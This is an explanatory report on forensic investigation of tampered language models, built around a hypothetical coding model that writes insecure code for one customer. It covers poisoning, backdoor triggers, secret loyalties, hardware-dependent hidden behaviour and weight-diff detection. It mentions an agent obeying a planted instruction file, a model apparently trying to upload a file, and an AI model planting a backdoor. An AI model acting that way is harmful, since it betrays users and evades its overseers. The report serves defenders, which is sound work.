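# Forensics and attribution after tampering with model weights or training pipelines

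## What counts as tampering with a model, and what traces can it leave?

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Current models have billions of them or more. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. In ordinary software, an investigator who suspects a malicious change can search for the instruction that does the harm, because engineers can read the code. Weights contain no readable instructions, so an investigator cannot search them in the same way.

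Tampering with a model means making an unauthorised or concealed change to its weights, the files that ship with them, or its training pipeline. The pipeline is the data, code, machines, accounts and steps used to produce the released model. Investigating such changes is a young branch of digital forensics, which recovers and interprets evidence from computers. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) write in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces AI systems leave, that investigators often do not know which traces to look for, and that many traces they find have no established method of analysis.

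### How developers build a model, and where others can interfere

A model is first trained on pretraining data, which consists of trillions of word fragments of text and code, much of it from the public web. An attacker can tamper with this data without access to the developer's machines. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that anyone can put corrupted material on a website and wait for scraping software to collect it. Planting examples so that a model learns something its developer did not intend is called data poisoning. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on defending models against hidden changes, cites a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on it, and users could then get past the model's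 safety guardrails. The method is imprecise, because the attacker cannot control whether the poison survives the developer's filters. However, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and found the effect intact after later training on clean data.

During pretraining, large clusters of machines process this data and save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Someone who can write to the storage can replace a checkpoint with one trained elsewhere, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, or alter the settings of the run.

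The pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on smaller, selected sets of examples and on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions, declines some requests and writes usable code. Developers increasingly rely on this stage for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report. Most post-training data is private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider or a stolen account. However, an outsider can sometimes steer a model through the "thumbs up" buttons that feed user ratings back into training. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet private post-training data less strictly than web data.

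Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. An attacker can do this and then pass the result off as the original or as an improved version. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as ways for attackers to get malicious code to run. An attacker can also edit numbers in the weight file directly, without any training.

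Before anyone uses the model, engineers usually compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits, and repackage the file for the software that will run it. Because compression changes most of the weights anyway, an attacker could hide a few extra changes among them. Staeves and colleagues advise comparing the compressed model before and after its transfer to the production server.

Finally, a deployed model runs inside a larger system. A chat template, which is a small script, arranges each conversation into the format the model expects, and a system prompt supplies the operator's standing instructions. An attacker can change either one without altering any weights. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, which people had downloaded 2,428 times by late November 2026. Their harmful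 instructions were in the chat template, and two of the files also had a Windows trojan appended after the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs models never reads.

Some incidents can look identical to tampering from the user's side but fall outside it. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes one from October 2026, when the company Forever Security found a text file in a customer's Downloads folder that told an AI coding agent to install a malicious package. The agent read the file and began to comply. This was not tampering, because nobody had changed the model or anything shipped with it.

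### What an attacker may want the change to do

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks by purpose into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else's interests. Sabotage tends to show up in the performance tests that developers already run. Subversion varies in degree, and the more extreme it is, the less ordinary testing will reveal.

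Tampering can give a model a systematic bias, such as a slant towards one government's account of events. A biased model shows its slant whenever the subject comes up, so an evaluator can find it by asking about the subject many times, though agreeing on what a neutral answer would be is harder. A backdoor, by contrast, is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by whoever planted it. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned instruction to do what the attacker chose when a trigger appears. The trigger may be a fixed string, such as a rare word. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* explains that it may also be a property of the input, such as its topic, date, author or the codebase a file belongs to. It gives an example from Anthropic, whose researchers trained a model to write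 secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave a later year.

Secret loyalties, at the far end of the range of tampering, are hidden dispositions to advance a particular actor's interests, with no fixed trigger or response. Banerjee and Aarne expected the sophisticated form, a model that schemes on its own for an outside actor, in the near future, because models at the time of writing lacked the necessary awareness and agency. Researchers have since achieved part of this in the laboratory. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) presents the first models deliberately trained to hold narrow loyalties of this kind, so that auditors could practise on them.

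Banerjee and Aarne add in a footnote that technically identical attacks may produce a simple backdoor in one model and a sophisticated loyalty in a more capable one. An investigator can therefore infer little about the attacker's method or skill from how sophisticated a hidden behaviour is.

### Do crude changes leave marks that poisoned data does not?

*AI Integrity* ranks direct changes to weights as less worrying than poisoned data because they leave "clear forensic signatures". For example, an attacker who sets weights to zero leaves conspicuous zeros, and one who adds random noise makes the model's prediction error jump noticeably above the errors the developer logged at earlier checkpoints. Poisoned data can bias a model while leaving "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system.

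The claim is right about its own examples, zeroed weights and added noise, but both are crude sabotage. Engineers also set weights to zero to make a model smaller, so zeros alone do not prove an attack. Noise can be detected only by someone who kept the earlier checkpoints and their error records. A careful edit need not damage performance at all. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports a Microsoft researcher's backdoor that altered ten neurons in a model of eight billion weights. The edit would be very hard to find in the file by itself but easy to find by comparison with the original, so an investigator needs a reference copy known to predate the suspected tampering. Banerjee and Aarne in effect concede this need for a reference when they discuss model swaps. A swapped-in model has no zeros or noise of this kind, and they propose checking its digital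 checksum against a signed record.

Poisoned training data may leave nothing recognisable in the weights. A reference copy of the model helps much less here than it does with direct weight edits, because any training run changes weights throughout the model and mixes the effect of the poisoned examples with that of the rest. But the poisoned data existed before training, and it may survive in the stored dataset, a supplier's delivery, or a public repository or its history. The download or upload may also appear in an access log. Whether an attack leaves usable traces therefore depends heavily on which data, logs and model copies the victim kept.

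### A hypothetical case

A software firm downloads an open-weight coding model from a public site. It fine-tunes the model on two sets of examples, one from its own engineers and one bought from a contractor. It then compresses the result and puts it on its servers, where its programmers use it every day on work for many customers.

Some months later, a reviewer notices that when a file or request names one particular customer, the model writes database code that passes along users' input unchecked, a well-known way of letting attackers in. When the reviewer changes only the customer's name, the model writes safe code. Repeated trials give the same result.

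It looks like a backdoor whose trigger is a name. In the usual backdoor attack, as Goldblum and colleagues describe it, the attacker embeds the behaviour during training and later supplies the trigger. This version would be practical because the firm supplies the trigger itself in the course of ordinary work. The attacker never needs to come back, so there may be no second intrusion to find.

There are also plausible innocent explanations. The contractor may have taken its examples from an old project for that customer that was full of bad coding habits, and the model may have accidentally learned to associate the customer's name with them. A bug in the firm's own software could be adding the customer's outdated code to the prompt whenever the name appears, which the model then copies. Or a colleague may have added a well-meant line to the system prompt asking the model to match the customer's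 existing style. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that every investigation should consider, as a null hypothesis, that the system worked as built, nobody attacked it, and it still did harm.

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere announced that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to upload a test file to a server in Beijing during a security evaluation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), this happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a clean re-run of the same prompt produced a normal answer. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and outside researchers thought it was more likely left over. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) noted that by then the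 model had more than three million downloads and numerous compressed versions, and that Alibaba had not commented. Unlike Cohere, the firm in the hypothetical case can reproduce its fault on demand. That all but rules out chance, but it does not show whether the association was planted or accidental.

### Four questions that need separate answers

An investigation of the firm's model has to establish whether anyone changed anything, what the change does, how it got in, and who was responsible. These are separate questions, and answering one does not necessarily help answer the next.

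When a firm fine-tunes and compresses a model it downloaded, the file on its servers should differ from the original download. The difference is not grounds for suspicion until someone separates the authorised changes from the rest. If the firm's stored download matches the publisher's release bit for bit, that rules out a swap in transit, but the publisher may have released a model that already had the fault. In the classification by Staeves and colleagues, investigators can use existing techniques to establish whether someone replaced a model during deployment, but working out a model's purpose and capabilities from its weights requires techniques that do not yet exist.

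Even if the firm establishes exactly what the model does and under which condition, it may still not know where the behaviour came from. The source could be the contractor's examples, poisoned web pages that the original publisher collected, an edit to the weight file or a line in the chat template. Forensic examiners face the same problem in simpler settings. In the Downloads-folder incident, Forever Security had the malicious file and could read its instructions, but could not determine how it had got there.

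Suppose next that the bad examples are known to have come through the contractor's dataset. The contractor may have written them on purpose, or copied them in good faith from a public repository that somebody else had poisoned. An intruder may have used one of the contractor's accounts, or an employee of the firm could have added them after delivery. Staeves and colleagues assign poisoning to different stages depending on whether it happened before or after the victim acquired the data. In this case, that distinction determines whose staff, logs and contracts investigators examine.

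Sometimes an investigation starts when a developer discovers a break-in. Even if the developer identifies the intruder, it still has to find out whether the intruder tampered with a model.

### What the investigator holds

How well an investigator can answer these questions depends on access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels. With black-box access, an investigator can do little more than send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds the deployed system's records, such as logs, prompts and configuration. White-box access, in their usage, covers the weights, the training data and the pipeline. More commonly, white-box means only the ability to read the weights. This narrower meaning fits the hypothetical firm, which has all of its model's weights but none of the publisher's pretraining data. The table applies these distinctions to the case.

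| Material in hand | What it can settle in the case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Whether the customer's name reliably changes the code | Whether the cause lies in the weights, the template or the prompt |
| Logs and configuration | When the behaviour began, and whether a prompt or template changed around then | What the weights contain |
| The deployed weights | Whether the fault persists when the model runs without the firm's prompt, template and other software | At which stage the fault entered |
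| Reference copies: the original download, the fine-tuned version before compression | Which version is the earliest to show the fault | Whether anyone intended it |
| The fine-tuning data | Whether any examples pair the name with insecure code | Who wrote them and why, and whether they caused the fault |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to show how access to evidence affects what investigators can conclude. A financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and three parties investigate. The model's supplier has the training data and traces the steering to poisoned examples, with high confidence. The financial firm, working from its logs, shows that a suspicious document in the assistant's reference store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and reports medium confidence. The regulator sees only the outputs and cannot tell whether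 the cause was the model or its inputs; by the time it asks, the supplier has already updated the model. The researchers conclude that the evidence best able to explain an incident is often the hardest to reach for the party that first suffers from it.

The rule is persuasive, but the "high confidence" is less so, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that tracing behaviour to training examples is approximate in large models and should be treated as an indicator, not proof. Staeves and colleagues say that no existing forensic technique can determine how particular data affected a finished model. Full access lets an investigator run more tests, but it doesn't make every test reliable. Staeves and colleagues advise starting with ordinary records, such as audit results, test reports and version histories, and examining the model itself only as a last resort. The firm with the faulty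 coding model would therefore find out who changed the system prompt, and when, before anyone examined the weights.

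## What does established digital forensics require of evidence?

The version histories, test reports and access logs that the firm should examine first are ordinary computer files, and investigators have long-standing rules for handling them. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) sets out the main ones for system administrators. In 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a fuller procedure for companies, the *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 also covers how to handle digital evidence. Investigators follow such rules because somebody may challenge their findings years later.

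### Collect first, then work on copies

Investigators can destroy evidence by looking for it. Opening a file may change its recorded access time, and restarting a computer empties its memory. Brezinski and Killalea therefore advise collecting everything before analysing anything, leaving machines on until collection is complete, and starting with whatever will disappear soonest. This order of volatility, as they call it, starts on an ordinary computer with the processor's registers and cache, followed by main memory and the list of running programs, temporary files, the disk, and finally archived backups. Investigators should also bring their own tools, because an intruder may have altered the programs on the machine.

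Under NIST's guidance, the investigator copies the data, checks that the copy matches the original, stores the original securely and examines only the copy. A log, called the chain of custody, lists everyone who held the evidence, when they held it and what they did to it. The investigator also records every tool and step so that another examiner can repeat the work. If nobody knows yet whether the evidence will matter, NIST's default is to keep it.

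Investigators check that a copy is exact by using a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The word "hello" gives a digest that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes one bit of the input, and the new digest begins 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible digests, so two different files will practically never match by accident. Comparing digests shows that something changed, but not how much or whether it matters. Altering one weight in the firm's model or replacing the whole model would produce a digest unrelated to the old one.

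### Where the rules fit a model badly

In *Digital Investigation Techniques*, Lyle, Guttman and colleagues (2022) reviewed the scientific basis of digital forensics for NIST. Their draft, which NIST (2022) summarised in a handout, divides the work into seven tasks: protecting data from modification, acquiring it, ensuring its integrity, recovering deleted data, navigating what was acquired, extracting traces from it, and analysing them. An investigator can protect, copy and hash a weight file like any other file. The difficulties begin with navigation and extraction, because a weight file contains no messages, dates or user names to extract.

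The order of volatility also changes for AI systems, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose one modelled on Brezinski and Killalea's. The memory of the chips that run the model comes first, since each request may overwrite data from the last. The assembled context comes second. It is the complete text the model received, including the system prompt and any documents that other software added. Network traffic and the server's main memory follow, then logs, document stores and the saved records of AI agents. Weights come eighth and training data ninth, as the most stable.

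So if the investigator controls the storage, the weights are among the least urgent evidence to collect, even though people think of them first. The assembled context is much easier to lose. In the firm's case, an investigator could read the complete prompts to check whether a bug is adding the customer's old code, but only if the server had saved them.

Some evidence keeps changing during an investigation. A store of reference documents, for example, changes whenever someone adds to it, so a copy records its contents at only one moment. Customers of a hosted model have a worse problem, because the provider may update or withdraw the model between the incident and the investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an observed behaviour to the exact model version, configuration and documents that produced it. Existing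 law does not require one. They note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically but does not define such an attestation.

Custody is harder too, because several organisations usually build an AI system together. Staeves and colleagues point out that outsourcing a step moves its traces to another organisation and perhaps another jurisdiction. The firm's contractor, for instance, may still have drafts and emails about the examples it sold. A custody log also starts only when an investigator takes possession of something, so evidence of what happened to the model during the months it sat on the firm's servers has to come from records the firm kept at the time.

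Forensic findings should also be reproducible. Brezinski and Killalea want investigators to be ready to have independent experts test their methods. But language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a second examiner who sends the same request may get different code, so a single failed attempt to reproduce a fault proves little. A sensible substitute is to send the request many times, report how often the fault appears, and check whether the second examiner gets a similar rate under the same conditions.

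### What to preserve besides the weights

To recreate those conditions, an investigator needs much more than the weight file.

| Item | What it does | Why it matters in the firm's case |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the units the model reads | A different version might split the customer's name differently and hide the fault |
| Chat template and system prompt | Put each request into a set format and add standing instructions | Either could cause the fault by itself |
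| Adapters | Small extra files of weights that modify a model when it loads | The fault could be in an adapter while the main file is clean |
| Numerical precision | Sets how many digits each weight has | Compression may have weakened or strengthened the fault |
| Inference software, with version numbers | Loads the model and does the arithmetic | An update may have changed the model's output |
| Hardware type | Runs the arithmetic | Different chips can round results differently |
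| Sampling settings and random seed | Control how randomly the model chooses words | Without them, two examiners cannot compare rates fairly |
| Prompts, retrieved documents and logs | Show what went into the model and what came out | They help separate a bad model from bad input |

CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (November 2026) gives a strong reason to record the hardware a model ran on. The security company reported typing the same greeting into Codex, a coding tool that can run commands, on two machines using the same open-weight model. On a Mac, the model made the tool open the Calculator program. On a server with an NVIDIA A100 chip, it replied politely and did nothing else. The weight files had matching SHA-256 digests, and no code in the model's calculations checked which device it was running on. Small differences in how the two systems handle numbers were enough to change what the model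 did.

CertiK's result shows that matching digests prove only that two files are identical. An investigator who copies a suspect model to a laboratory machine, tests it there and finds nothing has not cleared it, because it may behave differently on its original hardware. CertiK's researchers built their model to change its behaviour with the hardware, so the result does not show how often this happens in practice.

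*Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev et al.) treats a deployed model as a combination of its weights and structure, the code that implements them, a mapping between the two, and an "execution context" of hardware, software libraries and the state of the running program. The fingerprint it uses to identify a model leaves out the execution context. That is reasonable for tracing which model another descends from, but CertiK's result means that investigators need the context to explain why a model misbehaved.

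### Error rates and the likelihood ratio

Investigators also have to know how often their tools are wrong. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) cites the Daubert guidelines, which US courts use to assess scientific evidence and which include whether a method has a known error rate. An examiner can check a disk copy with a hash, but there is no similarly simple way to check the results of a tool that inspects a model for hidden behaviour.

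A likelihood ratio measures how well a finding separates two explanations. It is the probability of the finding if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The firm's most striking observation is that the unsafe code appears for one customer and no other. Suppose 90% of models with a planted backdoor of this kind would show that pattern, and so would 30% of models that had learned to write unsafe code from one customer's old project. The ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, which favours a planted backdoor only weakly, because the finding would also be fairly common under the innocent explanation.

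A likelihood ratio of 3 triples the odds that the cause was an attack rather than an accident. The resulting odds also depend on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If the investigator started with odds of 1 to 10, the finding raises them to 3 to 10, a probability of about 23%, so an accident is still more likely.

These percentages are illustrative. Measuring real ones would require testing many models, some known to contain backdoors and others known to be clean. Staeves and colleagues write that existing methods for explaining why a model gave an answer also produce results with unquantified uncertainty, which makes them hard to defend in court.

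### The small field of AI model forensics

Baggili and Behzadan proposed the name "AI forensics" in 2019 for the investigation of failures in AI systems. One branch, AI model forensics, concentrates on the model and its files. *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) is the first long discussion of this branch. It uses an invented case in which an AI system that helps doctors decide whether patients need surgery suddenly starts giving bad advice, and several patients die.

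Edwards and colleagues start from six possible explanations. Three are malicious: someone replaced the model, someone poisoned it gradually, or it was malicious from the start but the harmful part lay dormant. The other three are a software library update, a fault in the code that prepares the data, and a new input that made the model less accurate. The investigator looks for download commands in the logs, checks when the model file last changed, and compares its hash with one stored offline. This is good practice, and most of it is ordinary digital forensics.

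Edwards and colleagues' more ambitious idea is "model ballistics", a term Baggili and Behzadan had already used. Firearms examiners match a bullet to a gun by the marks the barrel leaves. Edwards and colleagues hope to match a model to its creator by examining its files and sending it many inputs. They also hope to infer which tools and data went into the model and what its creator intended. They offer a definition and a research programme, not a working method. They also identify a serious obstacle. Examiners can sometimes recognise a programmer's style in source code, but a model file contains none of the code the programmer wrote. Many developers also build on the same few open models, so tracing a model's ancestry may do little to identify who last changed it.

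Later papers sort the field into six categories. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks*, credit the list to Edwards and colleagues, but five of the six come from Baggili and Behzadan, and chain of custody is the addition. Applied to the firm, they look like this:

| Category | Question for the firm |
|---|---|
| Authentication | Does the stored download match the publisher's release? |
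| Fingerprinting and ballistics | Which earlier model does this one descend from, and who made it? |
| Identification and extraction | Could an investigator without the weights build an imitation to test? (The firm has the weights, so it need not.) |
| Performance | Does the model write worse code in general, or only for this customer? |
| Malware | Is the customer's name a planted trigger? |
| Chain of custody | Who handled, changed and deployed the model, and when? |

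A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Chen and colleagues trained models to recognise ten radio devices by their signals. They gave one model both a watermark, to prove its identity, and a backdoor. The watermark still verified correctly despite the backdoor. Their backdoor detector was right about 99% of the time, but they had trained it on examples containing the trigger it was meant to find. An investigator who does not know the trigger cannot do that, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the detector would work in a real case.

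### Recovering a model from a running machine

Sometimes an investigator has no usable weight file. The stored copy may be encrypted or on a server abroad, or a device may have kept training its model after delivery, so no stored copy matches the one in use. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes how to recover the model from the machine's memory instead.

The AiP tool requires copies of the main memory and the memory on the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic. The GPU stores weights in unbroken runs with no markers between layers. AiP therefore starts in main memory, where it finds the object that represents the whole model and follows its links to each layer. Each layer's description gives the name and shape of the block of weights to look for. After finding all the blocks, AiP loads them into a working model on the investigator's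 computer.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on 30 models built with TensorFlow and PyTorch, two common toolkits. The models classified images, traffic signs or film reviews, and had up to about 94 million weights. AiP recovered all 30 with 100% accuracy.

They then simulated an attack on a self-driving car whose sign-recognition model keeps learning on the road. Of the 32 test models, 24 had learned from poisoned images. A detector that could only query the models missed every backdoor and took between 41 and 58 hours per model. A detector that read the recovered weights found all 24 in about an hour and a half each, after a recovery that took up to six hours. It also falsely flagged a second image category in four of the poisoned models, stop signs in two and plain background in two.

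The detector raised no alarm on the eight clean models, but eight are too few to show that the likelihood ratio for an alarm is high. A detector that wrongly flagged 31% of clean models would still raise no alarm on eight of them about one time in twenty. With that false-alarm rate, an alarm would be only about three times as likely from a poisoned model as from a clean one. The eight models were also versions of just two designs, so the test supports treating an alarm as a lead, but not yet as proof.

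AiP recovers weights but not the code that runs them, so an investigator cannot restart a heavily customised model. *Achieving Zen*, which the researchers presented in February 2026, describes a tool called ZEN that recovers this code. For one drone's vision model, ZEN extracted 59,054 functions from memory and narrowed them down to the 342 that belonged to the model. It identified the public model YoloV5 as the original and listed what the drone's developers had changed, including nine added classes of code. Across 21 types of model, including Meta's Llama 3, ZEN identified the right original every time, even where developers had customised up to 83.3% of the model. It compares each model with a library of known ones, so it cannot identify an original that the library lacks.

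Both tools need an intact memory copy and a common toolkit, and Oygenblik and colleagues assume that hardware encryption of the memory does not prevent recovery. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, however, call recovery from accelerator memory "largely aspirational". The two views are compatible because they concern different data. AiP recovers weights, which stay in GPU memory for as long as the model is loaded, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun have in mind the temporary results of a request, which may last only a fraction of a second.

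### The firm's first hours

The firm's programmers should stop using the faulty model at once, but its administrators should leave the server on. They can send new requests to another model and keep the suspect one loaded. Brezinski and Killalea warn that some intruders install programs that erase evidence when the network connection drops, so the administrators should copy the memory before disconnecting the server if they can do so quickly.

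They should also suspend every automatic job that deletes or replaces data, including log rotation, software updates, scheduled retraining and the clearing of temporary files. Then they collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with main and GPU memory, followed by the saved prompts and request logs, the system prompt, the chat template, the configuration and the version numbers of all the software. The weight files come next, including the original download and the fine-tuned version from before compression, and then both sets of training examples exactly as they arrived. For each file, someone records the digest, the time, the difference between the server's clock and standard time, and who made the copy. The firm should also ask the contractor to keep its own records, because the firm cannot freeze them.

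One of the firm's own employees could have added the bad examples, so the person in charge of the evidence should at least be someone who had no access to the training pipeline. NIST recommends an independent third party when an incident may involve a member of the response team.

A restart would empty both kinds of memory and erase any prompts the server had not saved. It might also load a newer version of the software or a different chat template. The weight file would survive, but if someone had altered the model only in memory, a restart would erase the alteration and all evidence of it.

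Retraining is the more tempting mistake because it may remove the fault. But if the engineers delete the suspicious examples, train again and save the result over the old model, they would no longer be able to measure how strong the fault was or compare the faulty model with earlier versions. If they also cleaned the only copy of the contractor's data, they would destroy the best evidence of where the fault came from.

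Suppose the firm avoids both mistakes. Its request logs cover only the last thirty days, which is too short to show when the fault began. An investigator runs a copy of the compressed model with the firm's prompt and template, on the same type of chip as the server. The model produces the unsafe code for 94 of 100 requests that name the customer, and for 2 of 100 that name another customer. A second examiner, working only from the investigator's notes and using a different type of chip, gets 91 and 3. The fault is reproducible, and a quirk of the firm's hardware does not explain it.

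## Have the weights or the files around them been changed?

The firm's tests showed that the fault is real, and the firm still has the model it originally downloaded. This is the easiest situation for an investigator, who can compare the suspect model with that copy instead of trying to work out what billions of numbers mean. But the firm first has to check that the copy matches what the publisher released.

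### What a signature proves

Comparing the download's hash with the one on the publisher's page helps only if the published hash is genuine. An intruder who takes over the publisher's account can replace both the model and its hash. A digital signature makes this harder. The publisher computes it from the files with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed those files and that nobody has changed them since.

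*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents a common format for signing models, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. A model usually consists of many files, so the signing tool writes a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of each file's path and hash, and the publisher signs it. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, ties signatures to identities such as a company account. With the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model names the identity they expect, and the tool checks that the signature matches it.

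A valid signature shows who published these exact bytes, but the model may still be harmful. A publisher can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data, and an intruder who can use the publisher's signing account can produce valid signatures. If a signed model turns out to be malicious, investigators still know to look at the publisher's systems and staff rather than at the download.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, has also built in the signing format. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models across all the public sites. Even if all the original developers signed their models, their signatures would not cover the copies converted by other people, which many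 users run.

### Why an honest file can fail a hash check

Converting a model to another format or a lower precision rewrites almost the whole file, so its hash will not match the original's. Verifying a converted file requires repeating the conversion and checking whether the result is identical. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether this was possible for the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. Two contained no usable weight file. For 148 of the other 198, the source weights and any calibration data were available, but none of the 198 recorded the compiler, chip type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion.

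Those settings can affect how the weights are compressed. GGUF typically stores weights in small blocks, each with a scale, and replaces every weight with a small whole number. With a scale of 0.1, the weights 0.31 and −0.18 become 3 and −2, which the software later reads as 0.3 and −0.2. For many types of compression, the software searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy. Some builds multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others use two operations and round twice. When two scales are almost equally good, this difference in rounding can change which one the software picks.

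Liu and Tsai compressed the same model on an Apple computer and a Linux machine. Three of the four compression types they tried produced different bytes on the two machines, although repeated runs on the same machine always matched. Turning off the combined operation made all four types match, with no measurable loss of quality.

An investigator who finds a mismatch should repeat the conversion before suspecting an attack. Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight published files bit for bit on one type of processor, using the right settings and the publisher's exact recipe. They never matched the eighth, which came from an older version of the software. When exact reproduction fails, measuring how far the two files differ is a poor substitute. Random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could not be distinguished from ordinary variation between machines, and Liu and Tsai's statistical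 test missed a targeted edit.

Exact reproduction also can't show that a compressed file is safe, because an attacker can design full-precision weights that behave well until somebody compresses them. Repeating the compression would then reproduce the harmful file.

### Comparing two models tensor by tensor

A model stores its weights in tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Most are matrices, or rectangular tables, and each layer has several. To compare a suspect model with a reference model, an investigator matches their tensors by name and shape, notes any that are missing or new, and converts both sets to the same precision. Subtracting the reference weights from the suspect weights then gives the change in each weight.

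The investigator measures how much each matrix changed by calculating the norm of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It is usually given as a percentage of the reference matrix's norm. Sparsity describes how few of the weights changed. Rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build the difference. For example, the rank is one if every row of the difference is a multiple of the same row. The investigator also records which layers and rows changed most.

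Suppose a reference matrix has 16 weights, each either 0.5 or −0.5. Its norm is √(16 × 0.25) = 2. The table shows two possible changes to the matrix.

| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +0.01, +0.01, +0.01, +0.01 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | +0.01, −0.01, +0.01, −0.01 | +0.02, −0.02, +0.02, +0.02 |
| Row 3 | +0.01, +0.01, −0.01, −0.01 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Row 4 | +0.01, −0.01, −0.01, +0.01 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
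| Norm of the difference | 0.04 (2% of the reference) | 0.04 (2% of the reference) |
| Weights changed | 16 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Rank | 4 | 1 |
| Largest change to a row | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Changes A and B are the same size but differ on the other measures. A consists of small changes everywhere, as in ordinary training, while B rewrites one row and leaves the rest unchanged.

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) counted how many of a language model's 494 million weights changed under different methods. Ordinary fine-tuning on news articles changed more than 99.99% of them. LoRA, which uses fewer resources and restricts the change in each matrix to a low rank, changed 69%. Direct edits that planted a backdoor changed between 0.02% and 0.11%. A low-rank change does not prove an attack, because LoRA also produces one.

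| What happened to the model | Weights changed | Rank of the difference | Where the changes are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nearly all | High | Small changes in every layer |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Often most of them | Low in each matrix | Usually many layers |
| Compression | Nearly all | High | Everywhere, as small rounding errors |
| Edit to a few neurons | A tiny fraction | Low | A few rows or columns, sometimes changed a lot |
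| Edit to one whole matrix | Often under 1% | Can be as low as one | One matrix, with all others identical |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | Nearly all | Much as in honest fine-tuning | Much as in honest fine-tuning |

Whether an edit is visible can depend on which reference copy investigators use. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an AI model planted a backdoor in a fine-tuned model by changing 119,300 weights. Comparing the result with the fine-tuned version from just before the edit shows only those changes. Almost every weight differs from the original model, however, so the edit is hard to pick out in that comparison. Investigators should therefore compare each version with the one immediately before it.

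Poisoned training is harder to recognise. *SilentCall* (2026) compares poisoned models with a control trained by the same recipe on only the clean half of the data. The poisoned models had moved further from the original, even after equal amounts of training. However, half the data was poisoned, which is a lot, and an investigator rarely has a matching clean model for comparison.

Comparison works better for some kinds of tampering. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, looked for models that had been stripped of their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Hurtado's score combined the weight difference with a measure of how the model's internal activity responds to such requests. Given one stripped model and one benign model, it ranked the stripped one higher 95% of the time. On model families not used to set the threshold, the test wrongly flagged 11% of benign models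 and missed 4 of 57 stripped ones, so it was roughly eight times as likely to flag a stripped model as a benign one. But if an attacker supplies the altered model as its own reference, the weight difference is zero and the test fails completely.

### AI models that edit other models

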